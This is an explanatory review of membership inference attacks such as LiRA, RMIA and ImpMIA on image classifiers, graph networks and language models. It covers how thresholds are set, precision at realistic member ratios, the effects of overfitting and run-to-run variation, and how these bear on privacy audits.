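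RMIA's results on CIFAR-100 are similar to LiRA's, but those on CINIC-10 are hard to interpret. With full knowledge it found only 0.24% of members, which Golbari and colleagues acknowledge is lower than what Zarifzadeh and colleagues reported. The online version found more members when the reference models had the wrong hyperparameters, so the attack was probably not working properly even with the right ones. Golbari and colleagues used the settings recommended for each dataset in RMIA's own code, and report that small changes in normalisation, architecture, optimizer or learning-rate schedule severely weakened the attack at very low FPR. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had chosen those settings for differently trained networks. Retuning them, with a reference model as the target, might have helped.

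### Online and offline attacks with nothing known

With all three kinds of knowledge missing, offline LiRA found almost no members on any dataset, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Online LiRA still found 0.55% to 7.90% of members. RMIA's two versions differed little, with the offline version slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and slightly behind on CINIC-10.

A likely reason is that offline LiRA has no IN models, so it cannot discount records that training barely affects. It treats any unusually confident output as evidence of membership, even when the output is unusual only because the reference models were wrong.

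The implementation may also be at fault. Golbari and colleagues ran LiRA with the code released for RMIA. Even with full knowledge, its offline AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.58, just below the 0.59 of a simple loss threshold. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got similarly weak results for offline LiRA.

### How ImpMIA works

ImpMIA searches the model's weights for traces of the training records. It relies on the implicit bias of gradient descent, the tendency to reach a particular kind of solution when many different weights would fit the training set perfectly.

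A record's margin is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. Under certain conditions, gradient descent moves the weights towards a point that satisfies the optimality conditions of this problem: find the smallest weights that give every training record a margin of at least 1. These are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and they imply that, up to an overall scale,

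weights = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ.

The sum runs over the training records. Each g is the gradient of one record's margin, which lists how much that margin would change as each weight changes. Each λ is a nonnegative coefficient that, in theory, is positive only for records whose margin is exactly 1, the ones closest to being misclassified.

Weight decay gives a similar equation with a simpler derivation. Training converges when the penalty on large weights exactly balances the effect of the training records, so the weights must be a weighted sum of those records' gradients.

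The attacker knows the weights and can compute the gradient of any candidate record, so only the coefficients are unknown. Suppose a toy model has weights (3, 2, 0) and the candidates' gradients are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 1, 1). The only combination that gives these weights is 3A + 2B + 0C, so A and B are members and C is not. Real networks have many more weights than the pool has records, so the solution is also unique there as long as no gradient is a combination of the others.

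The attack runs as follows:

1. Discard the candidates that the target misclassifies, because members are more likely to be classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 this removes 4% to 25% of the pool.
2. Compute the margin gradient of each remaining image and of its mirror image.
3. Divide the weights into blocks of about 150,000. For CIFAR-100, use only the last convolutional layers.
4. In each block, search for coefficients that make the weighted sum of gradients point in the same direction as the weights. Penalise negative coefficients and reduce the influence of records with large margins.
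5. Combine each record's coefficients across the blocks, ignoring extreme values and favouring records whose coefficients are consistently high.
6. Adjust the result slightly for the record's margin and class. A higher final score means "member".

The mathematical result covers only a restricted class of networks trained in very small steps, which excludes a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary SGD, so the evidence that ImpMIA works on such networks is experimental. The attack also did not depend on weight decay. On CIFAR-10, it found 2.93% of members without weight decay and 2.76% with it.

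### ImpMIA's results

The table compares the TPR of ImpMIA with that of online LiRA at an FPR of 0.01%.

| | LiRA, full knowledge | ImpMIA, full knowledge | LiRA, nothing known | ImpMIA, nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA found about two to three and a half times as many members as ImpMIA when the attacker had full knowledge of the target's training, but ImpMIA found more when the attacker had none. ImpMIA's lead was smaller against two other architectures, where it found 1.59% of members to LiRA's 0.62% for VGG16 and 1.80% to 1.02% for ResNet-50. In a pool of 250,000 CIFAR-10 candidates, only a tenth of them members, ImpMIA found 3.00% of the members and LiRA found 0.54%.

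ImpMIA does better when the attacker knows less, even though it never uses the missing knowledge, because the test itself got easier. An FPR of 0.01% allows five false positives among 55,000 non-members. If the foreign images almost never score highly, all five can come from the 5,000 non-members that resemble the training data, which is an FPR of 0.1% among those. ImpMIA's TPR on CINIC-10 also rose, from 3.67% to 5.19%, when the pool grew without any foreign images. This rise may be chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error. Golbari and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of false positives allowed, but a larger pool also contains more high-scoring non-members.

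ImpMIA assumes that the pool contains most of the training set. In the toy model, if B is missing from the candidates, the closest the attacker can get to the direction of the weights is 2A + 1C. The non-member C now has a positive coefficient because it substitutes for B. On CIFAR-10, ImpMIA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 6.80% with the full training set in the pool to 3.01% with a tenth of it. At that point ImpMIA no longer had an advantage over LiRA, which had a TPR of 2.98% and a higher AUC.

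Golbari and colleagues estimate that ImpMIA takes 12 to 16 hours on one GPU, about a quarter of the time needed to train 256 reference models for 400 epochs each. In their hardest scenario, however, the attacker trained reference models for only 100 epochs on 40,000 images, which by the same arithmetic would take about 19 hours.

### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison is relevant to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and holds a pool that includes its training data, because they can run either attack. A user of a closed service cannot run ImpMIA, which needs the model's weights. Access to the weights does not by itself explain ImpMIA's success, because three other attacks that used the weights found at most 0.11% of members when nothing was known about the target's training.

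But the LiRA attacker in these experiments was unusually passive. It picked one set of hyperparameters, all of them wrong, and never checked whether the reference models behaved like the target. KL-LiRA makes that check using only the target's outputs. Golbari and colleagues list the KL-LiRA paper in their references but do not test the method. An unknown number of epochs weakens KL-LiRA, so this would have been a hard case for it, but an attacker could also try several training-set sizes and keep the one that fits best.

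Other methods adapt the reference models more directly. Du and colleagues train theirs to imitate the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* describes a related approach by Galichin and colleagues, who use distillation to train reference models on the target's outputs and report better results than LiRA on image classifiers. An attacker who has the target's weights can also use BMIA, which replaces separately trained reference models with an approximate distribution over those weights, as *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* explains. Golbari and colleagues did not compare ImpMIA with BMIA, although it would be a natural comparison.

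Their own figures suggest how much matching could achieve. When the mixed pool was the only problem, so that the hyperparameters and the overall member ratio were right, online LiRA and ImpMIA were about level:

| | LiRA, online | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.94% | 2.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.66% | 11.60% |
| CINIC-10 | 3.73% | 3.28% |

An attacker who could recover the hyperparameters and the training-set size would therefore probably close most of the gap with ImpMIA. An attacker who could also identify and exclude the foreign images might outperform ImpMIA.

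ImpMIA also had an advantage in tuning. Golbari and colleagues chose its settings by attacking models trained in the same way as the targets and keeping whatever worked best at low FPR. A real attacker who does not know the training setup could not train such models. The effect is probably small, since several variants of the final scoring steps gave similar results and the same settings worked on other architectures.

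An internal auditor should prefer LiRA, which is stronger when the setup is known. For an outsider who has the weights and a pool that probably covers most of the training set, ImpMIA is a useful addition to reference models matched to the target. If the pool's coverage is low or unknown, there is little reason to expect ImpMIA to do better.

### A mismatch test on graph networks

The mismatch test by Lassila and colleagues also combined several wrong guesses. It targeted graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, using information from neighbouring nodes. The reference models had a different architecture and optimizer from the target's, and trained on 50% of the nodes instead of 35%. The attacker used eight reference models online and four offline. The table shows how the results changed from the matched to the mismatched setting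 on two citation datasets.

| | Cora, AUC | Cora, TPR at 1% FPR | Citeseer, AUC | Citeseer, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, online | 81.9% → 62.0% | 8.2% → 1.4% | 85.3% → 64.5% | 15.7% → 1.8% |
| LiRA, offline | 81.8% → 66.7% | 10.5% → 1.9% | 84.1% → 72.9% | 19.5% → 2.1% |
| RMIA, online | 81.5% → 71.5% | 15.6% → 3.8% | 83.9% → 74.6% | 20.0% → 6.6% |
| RMIA, offline | 79.7% → 69.2% | 15.6% → 4.6% | 82.5% → 74.8% | 23.6% → 13.5% |

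LiRA's performance fell more than RMIA's throughout, and at an FPR of 1% it was only slightly better than guessing. On Pubmed, a larger citation dataset, LiRA was already close to guessing with matched reference models, so the mismatch could not make it much worse. Offline LiRA was more robust than online LiRA here, the reverse of the image experiments. With only four IN and four OUT models, LiRA's estimates are poor even without a mismatch, and the test does not show whether 64 or more models would have made it as robust as RMIA.

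On a graph, using the wrong training share gives the reference models different inputs from the target for the same record, as well as a different number of records. When a model trains on a random part of the nodes, it keeps only the links between those nodes. A training node therefore keeps about 35% of its neighbours in the target but 50% in a reference model.

The experiment cannot show which wrong guess weakened the attack, because the share, architecture and optimizer all changed together and the targets differed from those in the matched test. *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) provides some evidence about architecture. It attacked several kinds of graph network using reference models of one simple type. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked as well as with the correct architecture, except against GraphSAGE models, where it became much weaker. Lassila and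 colleagues did not use GraphSAGE models as their Cora or Citeseer targets, so the training share and the optimizer may account for much of the drop in their attack's performance. But the older attack trained a classifier on the models' outputs instead of comparing each record with its own reference distribution, so it may have been less sensitive to architecture than LiRA is.

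## Setting the threshold and judging a positive result

Most published results use a threshold that the researchers chose with the target's true membership labels, which an outside attacker does not have. An outsider can instead set the threshold using the reference models. If these models match the target, the threshold usually wrongly flags about the intended share of non-members as members. How far to trust a positive result then depends mainly on how common members are among the candidates and how overfitted the target is.

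### Taking the threshold from reference models

To report a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, researchers usually sort the target's known non-members by score and pick the threshold that 0.1% of them exceed. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Carlini and colleagues and most later researchers set their thresholds this way. This allows a fair comparison of how well two attacks rank records, but an outsider cannot do it, because it requires knowing which records are non-members, and that is what the attack is meant to find out.

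The outsider does know the training set of every reference model, so the same paper takes the threshold from those:

1. Treat one reference model as the target and score all its members and non-members, using the other reference models as references.
2. Find the threshold that lets through the intended share of its non-members.
3. Repeat this for every reference model.
4. Apply the median of these thresholds to the real target.

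Taking the median threshold keeps one outlying reference model from distorting the result. If five reference models give thresholds for log Λ of 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6 and 9.0 (invented numbers), the median is 3.4. The mean is 4.5, and using it as the threshold would miss many members.

Lassila and colleagues also recommend using reference models as simulated targets. RMIA with γ = 1 has a simpler rule, which sets the threshold to one minus the intended FPR. They found that this rule did not hold on graph data, so an auditor should test it on a reference model before using it.

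### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. If r is the member ratio, which many papers call the membership prior, then

precision = r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR).

In the results below, LiRA reaches a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1% against a CIFAR-10 model trained with measures against overfitting. The table applies these rates to 100,000 candidates.

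| Member ratio | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 27 | 99 | 21% |

Every row uses the same attack and threshold, but a positive result is nearly conclusive in the first row and probably wrong in the last.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging attacks by their precision at realistic member ratios. In its example, a hospital trains a model on patients admitted during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city, so members would make up far less than half of the population. The paper also argues that an attacker would choose a threshold to suit a goal, such as high precision, rather than use a fixed one.

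The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged record is a member = r/(1 − r) × TPR/FPR.

In the example, TPR/FPR is 27, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 27. For 95% precision, the attacker needs a factor of 19 if half the candidates are members, 171 if 10% are, and 1,881 if 1% are.

Differential privacy limits this factor to about e^ε when δ is negligible. With ε = 1 and a member ratio of 10%, precision therefore cannot exceed 23%. Jayaraman and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for models trained with differential privacy.

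### Overfitting and transfer learning

Carlini and colleagues took the usual precautions against overfitting, but their targets were still far more confident about training images than about new ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tests LiRA when developers do more to prevent this gap. The researchers used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the Purchase-100 shopping records and GTSRB (about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs). For each kind of training, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and used each model once as the target, with the other 255 as references.

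The baseline used the same training as Carlini and colleagues. The regularised image models added random rotations, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and twice the weight decay. The shopping models, which cannot use image augmentation, used dropout and weight decay. For transfer learning, the researchers fine-tuned for five epochs a network pretrained on ImageNet, with similar regularisation.

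The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The last two columns give online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first with a separate variance for each record, then with a global variance.

| | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR, separate variances | TPR, global variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
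| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

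On CIFAR-10, regularisation cut LiRA's TPR from 10.3% to 2.7%, and transfer learning cut it further to 0.5%, while the model became more accurate. On CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, however, regularisation alone lowered accuracy by one to two points.

A small change in the outputs can cause such a large drop. Suppose regularisation narrowed the gap between the odd dog's IN and OUT means from 2.5 standard deviations to one. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline test's TPR for members like this dog would then fall from 28% to 1.8%.

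Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They show that LiRA works better when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right, and worse when predictions are more uncertain, for instance because the data are ambiguous. Two equally well-calibrated models can therefore differ in how much they leak.

The CIFAR-10 figures somewhat overstate the protection. An attacker who switches to a global variance finds 3.5% of members of the regularised models and 0.8% with transfer learning. This is an exception to the earlier rule that separate variances work better with more than 64 reference models, so an auditor of a well-regularised model should try both kinds of variance. The attack also queried the target only on flipped and shifted copies. The regularised models had trained on rotated and recoloured images too, and querying copies like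 those might have found more members.

The transfer-learning models also used a different network, EfficientNet-V2, but this does not explain the result, because LiRA's TPR was still only 0.8% when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained version of the original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested only the fine-tuning records, so their results do not show whether the final model leaks its pretraining images.

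### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The loss ratio reflects overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. Regularising the CIFAR-10 models only reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but it reduced the loss ratio from 71 to 1.9.

Across 41 training configurations, LiRA was generally more successful when the ratio was higher. In one series on CIFAR-10, wide residual networks trained with only flips and shifts had a ratio of 714, and LiRA with a global variance had a TPR of 8.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Also blanking out patches of the images lowered the ratio to 26 and the TPR to 5.9%. Adding rotation, colour changes and CutMix lowered the ratio to 1.35 and the TPR to 0.8%.

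A ratio of 2 is not a safe cut-off, although the researchers describe models below it as much less vulnerable. LiRA found 4.5% of the members of the baseline Purchase-100 models, which had a ratio of 1.7, but a smaller share for the regularised CIFAR-10 models, which had a ratio of 1.9. On CIFAR-100, adding transfer learning to regularisation raised the ratio but made the attack weaker. A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned very little. One model trained with extreme weight decay had a ratio of 1.00 and an accuracy of 19%.

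The ratio is most useful for comparing versions of a model trained on the same dataset. If it jumps between versions, the auditor should run the full attack, but a low ratio is no reason to skip the attack.

### How well the borrowed threshold works

The next table gives the precision of online LiRA on CIFAR-10 when the threshold is the median from the reference models. All figures are averages over 256 targets.

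| Training | Intended FPR | Variance | Actual FPR | Precision, half members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 0.1% | Separate | 0.189% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularised | 0.1% | Global | 0.103% | 97% | 79% | 27% |
| Regularised | 0.001% | Separate | 0.033% | 98% | 91% | 67% |
| Regularised | 0.001% | Global | 0.002% | 99% | 97% | 80% |
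| Transfer learning | 0.1% | Separate | 0.112% | 84% | 37% | 5% |
| Transfer learning | 0.1% | Global | 0.101% | 89% | 48% | 8% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | Separate | 0.017% | 91% | 71% | 49% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | Global | 0.002% | 97% | 84% | 59% |

At an intended FPR of 0.1%, using a borrowed threshold makes almost no difference on average. For the regularised models, precision at the two lower member ratios is 73% and 22%, close to the 75% and 21% calculated above for a threshold set on the target itself. Precision is low at these ratios because members are rare and the attack finds few of them. The researchers attribute more of this to thresholds that transfer poorly, but their results support that explanation only at the much stricter FPR of 0.001%.

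At that FPR, LiRA with separate variances had an average precision of 91% at a member ratio of 10% and 67% at 1%, with standard deviations of 12 and 35 points. The standard deviations are large because each target had only about 25,000 non-members, so one false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%. If the attack correctly flags 50 members of one target, its precision is 100% at any member ratio with no false positives, but a single false positive lowers it to 85% at a ratio of 10% and 34% at 1%. The 67% average therefore combines perfect results with poor ones, and few individual targets have a precision close to it.

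The small number of non-members also explains why precision was 100% whenever the researchers set the threshold on the target itself. With so few non-members, not even one false positive was allowed, so the threshold had to be above every non-member's score.

With separate variances, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% across the 256 targets, more than 30 times the intended rate, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. One target with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 with almost no false positives would produce both numbers, so the borrowed threshold may have worked on nearly every model and failed badly on one. If the attacker combined the flagged records from all 256 targets, precision at a member ratio of 10% would be 43% instead of 91%, because most of the false positives would come from targets where the threshold failed.

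An attacker could probably notice such a failure. This threshold flags well under 1% of all records on the reference models, so if it flags several percent on the target, the target clearly differs from them. Using the global variance avoided the problem and gave higher precision in every row.

These conditions favour a borrowed threshold, because the targets and reference models shared a training setup and data pool. If the setup or data differ, the actual FPR can be many times the intended one, as calculated earlier for errors in the OUT mean. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* also found that thresholds from reference models transfer poorly between datasets and architectures.

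### Do repeated runs flag the same records?

The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds, training 256 new models each time. They counted a record as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the models trained on it. They measured agreement between runs as the number of records flagged in every run divided by the number flagged in at least one.

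| Intended FPR | Agreement between two runs | Agreement among all 12 | Flagged in all 12 | Flagged in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 7.6% | 367 | 4,833 |
| 0.1% | 52% | 15.2% | 2,748 | 18,132 |

The agreement of 7.6% is less bad than it sounds, because this measure falls as the number of runs grows, even for records that most runs flag. If every record in question had an 80% chance of being flagged in each run, two runs would agree on 67% of them, but all 12 would agree on only 7%. At the stricter threshold, a typical run flagged about 1,550 records, and all 12 runs flagged about a quarter of these, which is a more informative comparison.

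Agreement fell further when the researchers also varied the training. With four different configurations and 16 runs in total, it was 2.5%.

The ranking of records was more stable than the flagged sets. The researchers scored each record by how far its median log likelihood ratio among IN models exceeded its median among OUT models. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83. Two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked records on average, and about 90% of the records that dropped out of the top 500 were still in the top 6%. A developer who wants to remove or protect the most exposed records should therefore take a generous share from the top of the ranking, or combine several runs, instead of relying on one strict threshold.

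This experiment replaces the targets as well as the reference models, so some of the disagreement comes from real differences between the targets. Two models trained with different seeds may memorise different images. An auditor of one finished model needs to know how much the answer changes when only the attack is repeated.

In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Shokri and colleagues' attack three times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and large parts of the three flagged sets did not overlap. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found less than 40% agreement between runs at an FPR of 0.1% for six attacks, including LiRA. Only the LOSS attack was consistent, because it involves no randomness. However, LOSS finds almost no members at that FPR, so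 its consistency does not show that it is accurate.

Wang and colleagues conclude that if each run finds different members, a single run underestimates how many records are exposed. They combined several attacks and several runs of each, and on CIFAR-10 the combination found five times as many members at an FPR of 0.1% as the best single attack. Anyone who combines attacks has to measure the FPR of the combination, because three attacks that each flag 0.1% of non-members can together flag up to 0.3%.

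### A flagged record may only resemble a member

An overall FPR can also hide a concentration of false positives among non-members that resemble members. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks frequently flag such non-members. They imagine an auditor who uses a membership test in court to show that a company trained on data it had no right to use. The company could discredit the auditor by showing how often the test flags similar records that the company never trained on. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these attacks can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which of them were in the training set.

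Reference models solve this problem only if the auditor has the similar records too. Suppose the company trained on a second photograph of the odd dog, taken a moment after the one under test, so the target gives the tested photograph a φ of 3.89. If the auditor does not have the second photograph, none of the OUT models trained on it. Their mean is still 1.5, and LiRA gives a ratio of 17 in favour of membership. If both photographs are in the auditor's pool, about half of the OUT models will have trained on the second one. Many of those will also give the first a high φ, and the ratio will fall.

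An auditor who wants to accuse someone of using a particular record should therefore measure the false positive rate on non-members that closely resemble it. Distinguishing the record from similar ones matters less for many purposes. For example, a patient may not care which of two nearly identical scans the developer used.

### Why an auditor may still want the worst case

Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% at a member ratio of 10% to count an attack as reliable. They argue that below this precision, a person the attack flags can plausibly deny being a member. At an FPR of 0.1%, reaching 95% precision requires a TPR of 17%. Carlini and colleagues' results meet this requirement on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

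This standard is sensible for an accusation about one record, but an internal auditor usually wants to know how much the model could reveal to the best attacker, including one with better methods than today's. For that purpose, the auditor can legitimately set the threshold using the membership labels they hold. A threshold that transfers badly doesn't protect the model, because the next attacker may choose a better one.

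The experiment with 12 runs also shows how far an average can understate the risk to particular records. In at least one run, the attack flagged about 400 of the 50,000 images in 64 or more of the 128 models trained on them, and in none of the 128 trained without them. For these images, the chance of detection in that run was at least 50%, while the average TPR at the same threshold was about 0.2%. None of them was this exposed in all 12 runs, so retraining can change who is at risk, but this variation doesn't protect someone whose record is exposed in the version the developer releases.

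An attack with moderate precision can also do harm. The paper that reports these experiments acknowledges that an attacker can use uncertain results to choose targets for further investigation. At a member ratio of 1%, a precision of 21% means that a flagged person is 21 times as likely to be a member as a random candidate. That may be enough for an attacker who can check the flagged people against other information. The attacker may also start with a list that has a higher proportion of members. Most people in a city are not in a hospital's training set, but many of those who visited its cancer clinic may be.

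Jebreel and colleagues also class any attack that trains two or more additional models as computationally demanding, which would cover almost every use of LiRA. This seems too strict for small models. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training all 256 models took about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The argument that well-trained models leak little is stronger, but it has exceptions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* lists several, including scarce data and unbalanced classes, which are both common in medicine and make overfitting hard to avoid. Jayaraman and colleagues found that models trained without differential privacy could be vulnerable to high-precision attacks even when members were rare. One of their attacks adds small random changes to a record and checks whether the loss rises, as it should if training has pushed the loss on that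 record close to a minimum. Combining this check with a threshold on the loss gave the highest precision.

### A checklist for reading a reported result

- Who set the threshold? If the researchers used the target's labels, the TPR shows how well the attack ranks records. To judge what an outsider could do, look for a threshold taken from reference models and the FPR that it actually produced.
- At what member ratio? Put the reported TPR and FPR into the precision formula with a ratio that fits the intended use, and try several if the true one is unknown. AUC alone is not enough for this calculation.
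- How overfitted was the model? Compare its test accuracy with that of good models for the same task, and look for the loss ratio as well as the accuracy gap. A TPR from a model with a loss ratio of 71 is a poor guide to a well-regularised one.
- Over how many runs? Check whether the researchers repeated the attack with new reference models, new targets or both, and how much the results varied. Also work out how many false positives the FPR represents, because a rate based on one or two records can change completely in the next run.

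## Large language models

Each reference model for a language model requires another pretraining run, and outsiders rarely know the training recipe or the data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small language models to test LiRA with well-matched references. Their paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, is the final version of the study cited in earlier sections. LiRA's AUC stayed below 70% on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a large dataset. Fine-tuned language models are much easier to attack, and training matching reference models for them is practical.

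### Why reference models are hard to get

During pretraining on a huge text collection, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If the target has a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, training 128 reference models the same way requires processing about 2.6 trillion tokens. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* describes retraining under conditions like the target's as the main obstacle to routine audits with reference models.

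An outsider with enough money to train reference models would still need the target's training recipe and similar data. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, explain that a good reference model would share the target's architecture and data distribution but have at least partly different training records, and that no such models exist for public pretrained language models. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, could not test closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, partly because these services do not return detailed token probabilities.

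The signal is also weak because a language model is usually trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, whereas the image classifiers that Golbari and colleagues attacked were trained on each image 400 times.

Attacks without reference models need less compute, but on pretrained models they often barely beat guessing. Some studies report AUCs of about 80%, but Hayes and colleagues warn that these studies used text from after the training cutoff as non-members, so the attacks may only have separated newer text from older text.

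### The large-scale study

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. Each reference model trained on a random half of a pool of texts. The largest pool held about 100 million texts, so each model trained on about 50 million, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training setup, so the results do not measure how much a mismatch would weaken the attack.

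The study used the model's loss on each text as the signal, in place of the logit-scaled confidence. LiRA reached an AUC of 67.8% with the loss but only 57.6% with averaged logits. Tao and Shokri object that the study's version of RMIA differs from the original, which Shokri co-invented, and that this may have weakened the attack.

The main comparison used a model with 140 million parameters that trained once on 7 million texts, or 2.8 billion tokens. With four IN and four OUT models, LiRA's AUC was 59.4% and RMIA's was 64.3%. With 64 of each, LiRA led by two points. The plots count only IN models, so "64" there means 128 models in all. Going from 256 to 512 models in total improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%, so training more models would probably not have helped much.

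### Model size, data and repeated passes

In the next experiment, every model was trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using training compute efficiently. The attacker used 128 reference models for each model size.

| Parameters | LiRA, AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 140 million | 67.8% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
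| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

The AUC does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may be responsible, or that a different rule for choosing the number of tokens might give steadier results. The learning rate may matter too. In a separate ten-pass run, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 57.3% after the first pass, ten points lower than in the single-pass run. Hayes and colleagues attribute this gap to variation between runs and very different learning rates.

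Model size had a clearer effect when all models trained on the same 8.3 million texts. Larger models were then consistently easier to attack, although their TPR also varied more from target to target.

The AUC for the 140-million-parameter model was highest, at 75.3%, with about a million training texts, and was below 70% with the smallest and largest training sets (50,000 and 10 million texts). A single pass over 50,000 texts probably gives the model too few training steps to learn much about any of them.

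Repeated passes had the largest effect:

- A 44-million-parameter model that trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 74.4%, compared with 62.0% for one pass over all of it. Both runs processed the same number of tokens.
- Ten passes over 7 million texts raised the 140-million-parameter model's AUC from 57.3% to 79.7%.
- With about 500,000 texts, the same model's AUC was 60.4% after one pass, 86.4% after two and 94.4% after three. After 13 passes, the attack was almost perfect.

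These gains do not fully hold at low FPRs. In the 44-million-parameter run, the attack found fewer members at the lowest FPRs after the second pass than after the first.

The most detailed TPR figures come from models that trained for one pass over about 524,000 texts, far less data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Each figure is an average over more than 120 target models of the same size.

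| FPR | TPR, 140 million parameters | TPR, 302 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 18.1% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the larger model is almost as exposed as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, for which LiRA found 8.4% of members. But models trained on the recommended amount of data are less exposed. When the 140-million-parameter model had trained on 7 million texts, only 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members. Half of all candidates were members, so being in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If 10% of the candidates were members, about 22% of the top-scoring texts would be members.

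A high score also did not mean that the model would repeat the text. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of these 1,000 texts and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability was 0.7%, and most were practically zero. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect as members.

### Are many detections no better than a coin flip?

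Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 targets with 302 million parameters on the same texts, changing only their order, and attacked all of them with the same reference models. The AUC hardly varied, but decisions about individual members did. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of correct detections involved texts that LiRA flagged in only 52 to 75 of the 127 targets. The researchers call these decisions statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, and conclude that even a correct detection of this kind is not reliable evidence about the text.

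That conclusion seems too strong. All 127 targets had trained on these texts, so the experiment measures how often LiRA flags a text in models trained on it, but not how often it would flag the same text in models that weren't. A coin flip would flag the text half the time in both cases, so a positive result would be no evidence of membership. If LiRA flags the text in half of the models trained on it and in one in 1,000 of the others, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 500.

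The FPR of one in 1,000 is an average, and some texts will have a higher rate. But there are probably few non-members that LiRA flags about half the time. Even at an FPR of 2%, only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip decisions, compared with 18% of members. The instability is therefore more of a reason to distrust negative results than positive ones, because LiRA could easily have flagged a member it missed if the developer had shuffled the data differently.

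### Turning token losses into one score

A language model has a separate loss, −log(p), for every token in a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. These losses add up to −log of the probability of the whole text, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average loss. Logit scaling makes practically no difference for a whole text, because the text's probability P is so small that 1 − P is almost 1 and log(P/(1 − P)) is almost equal to log(P).

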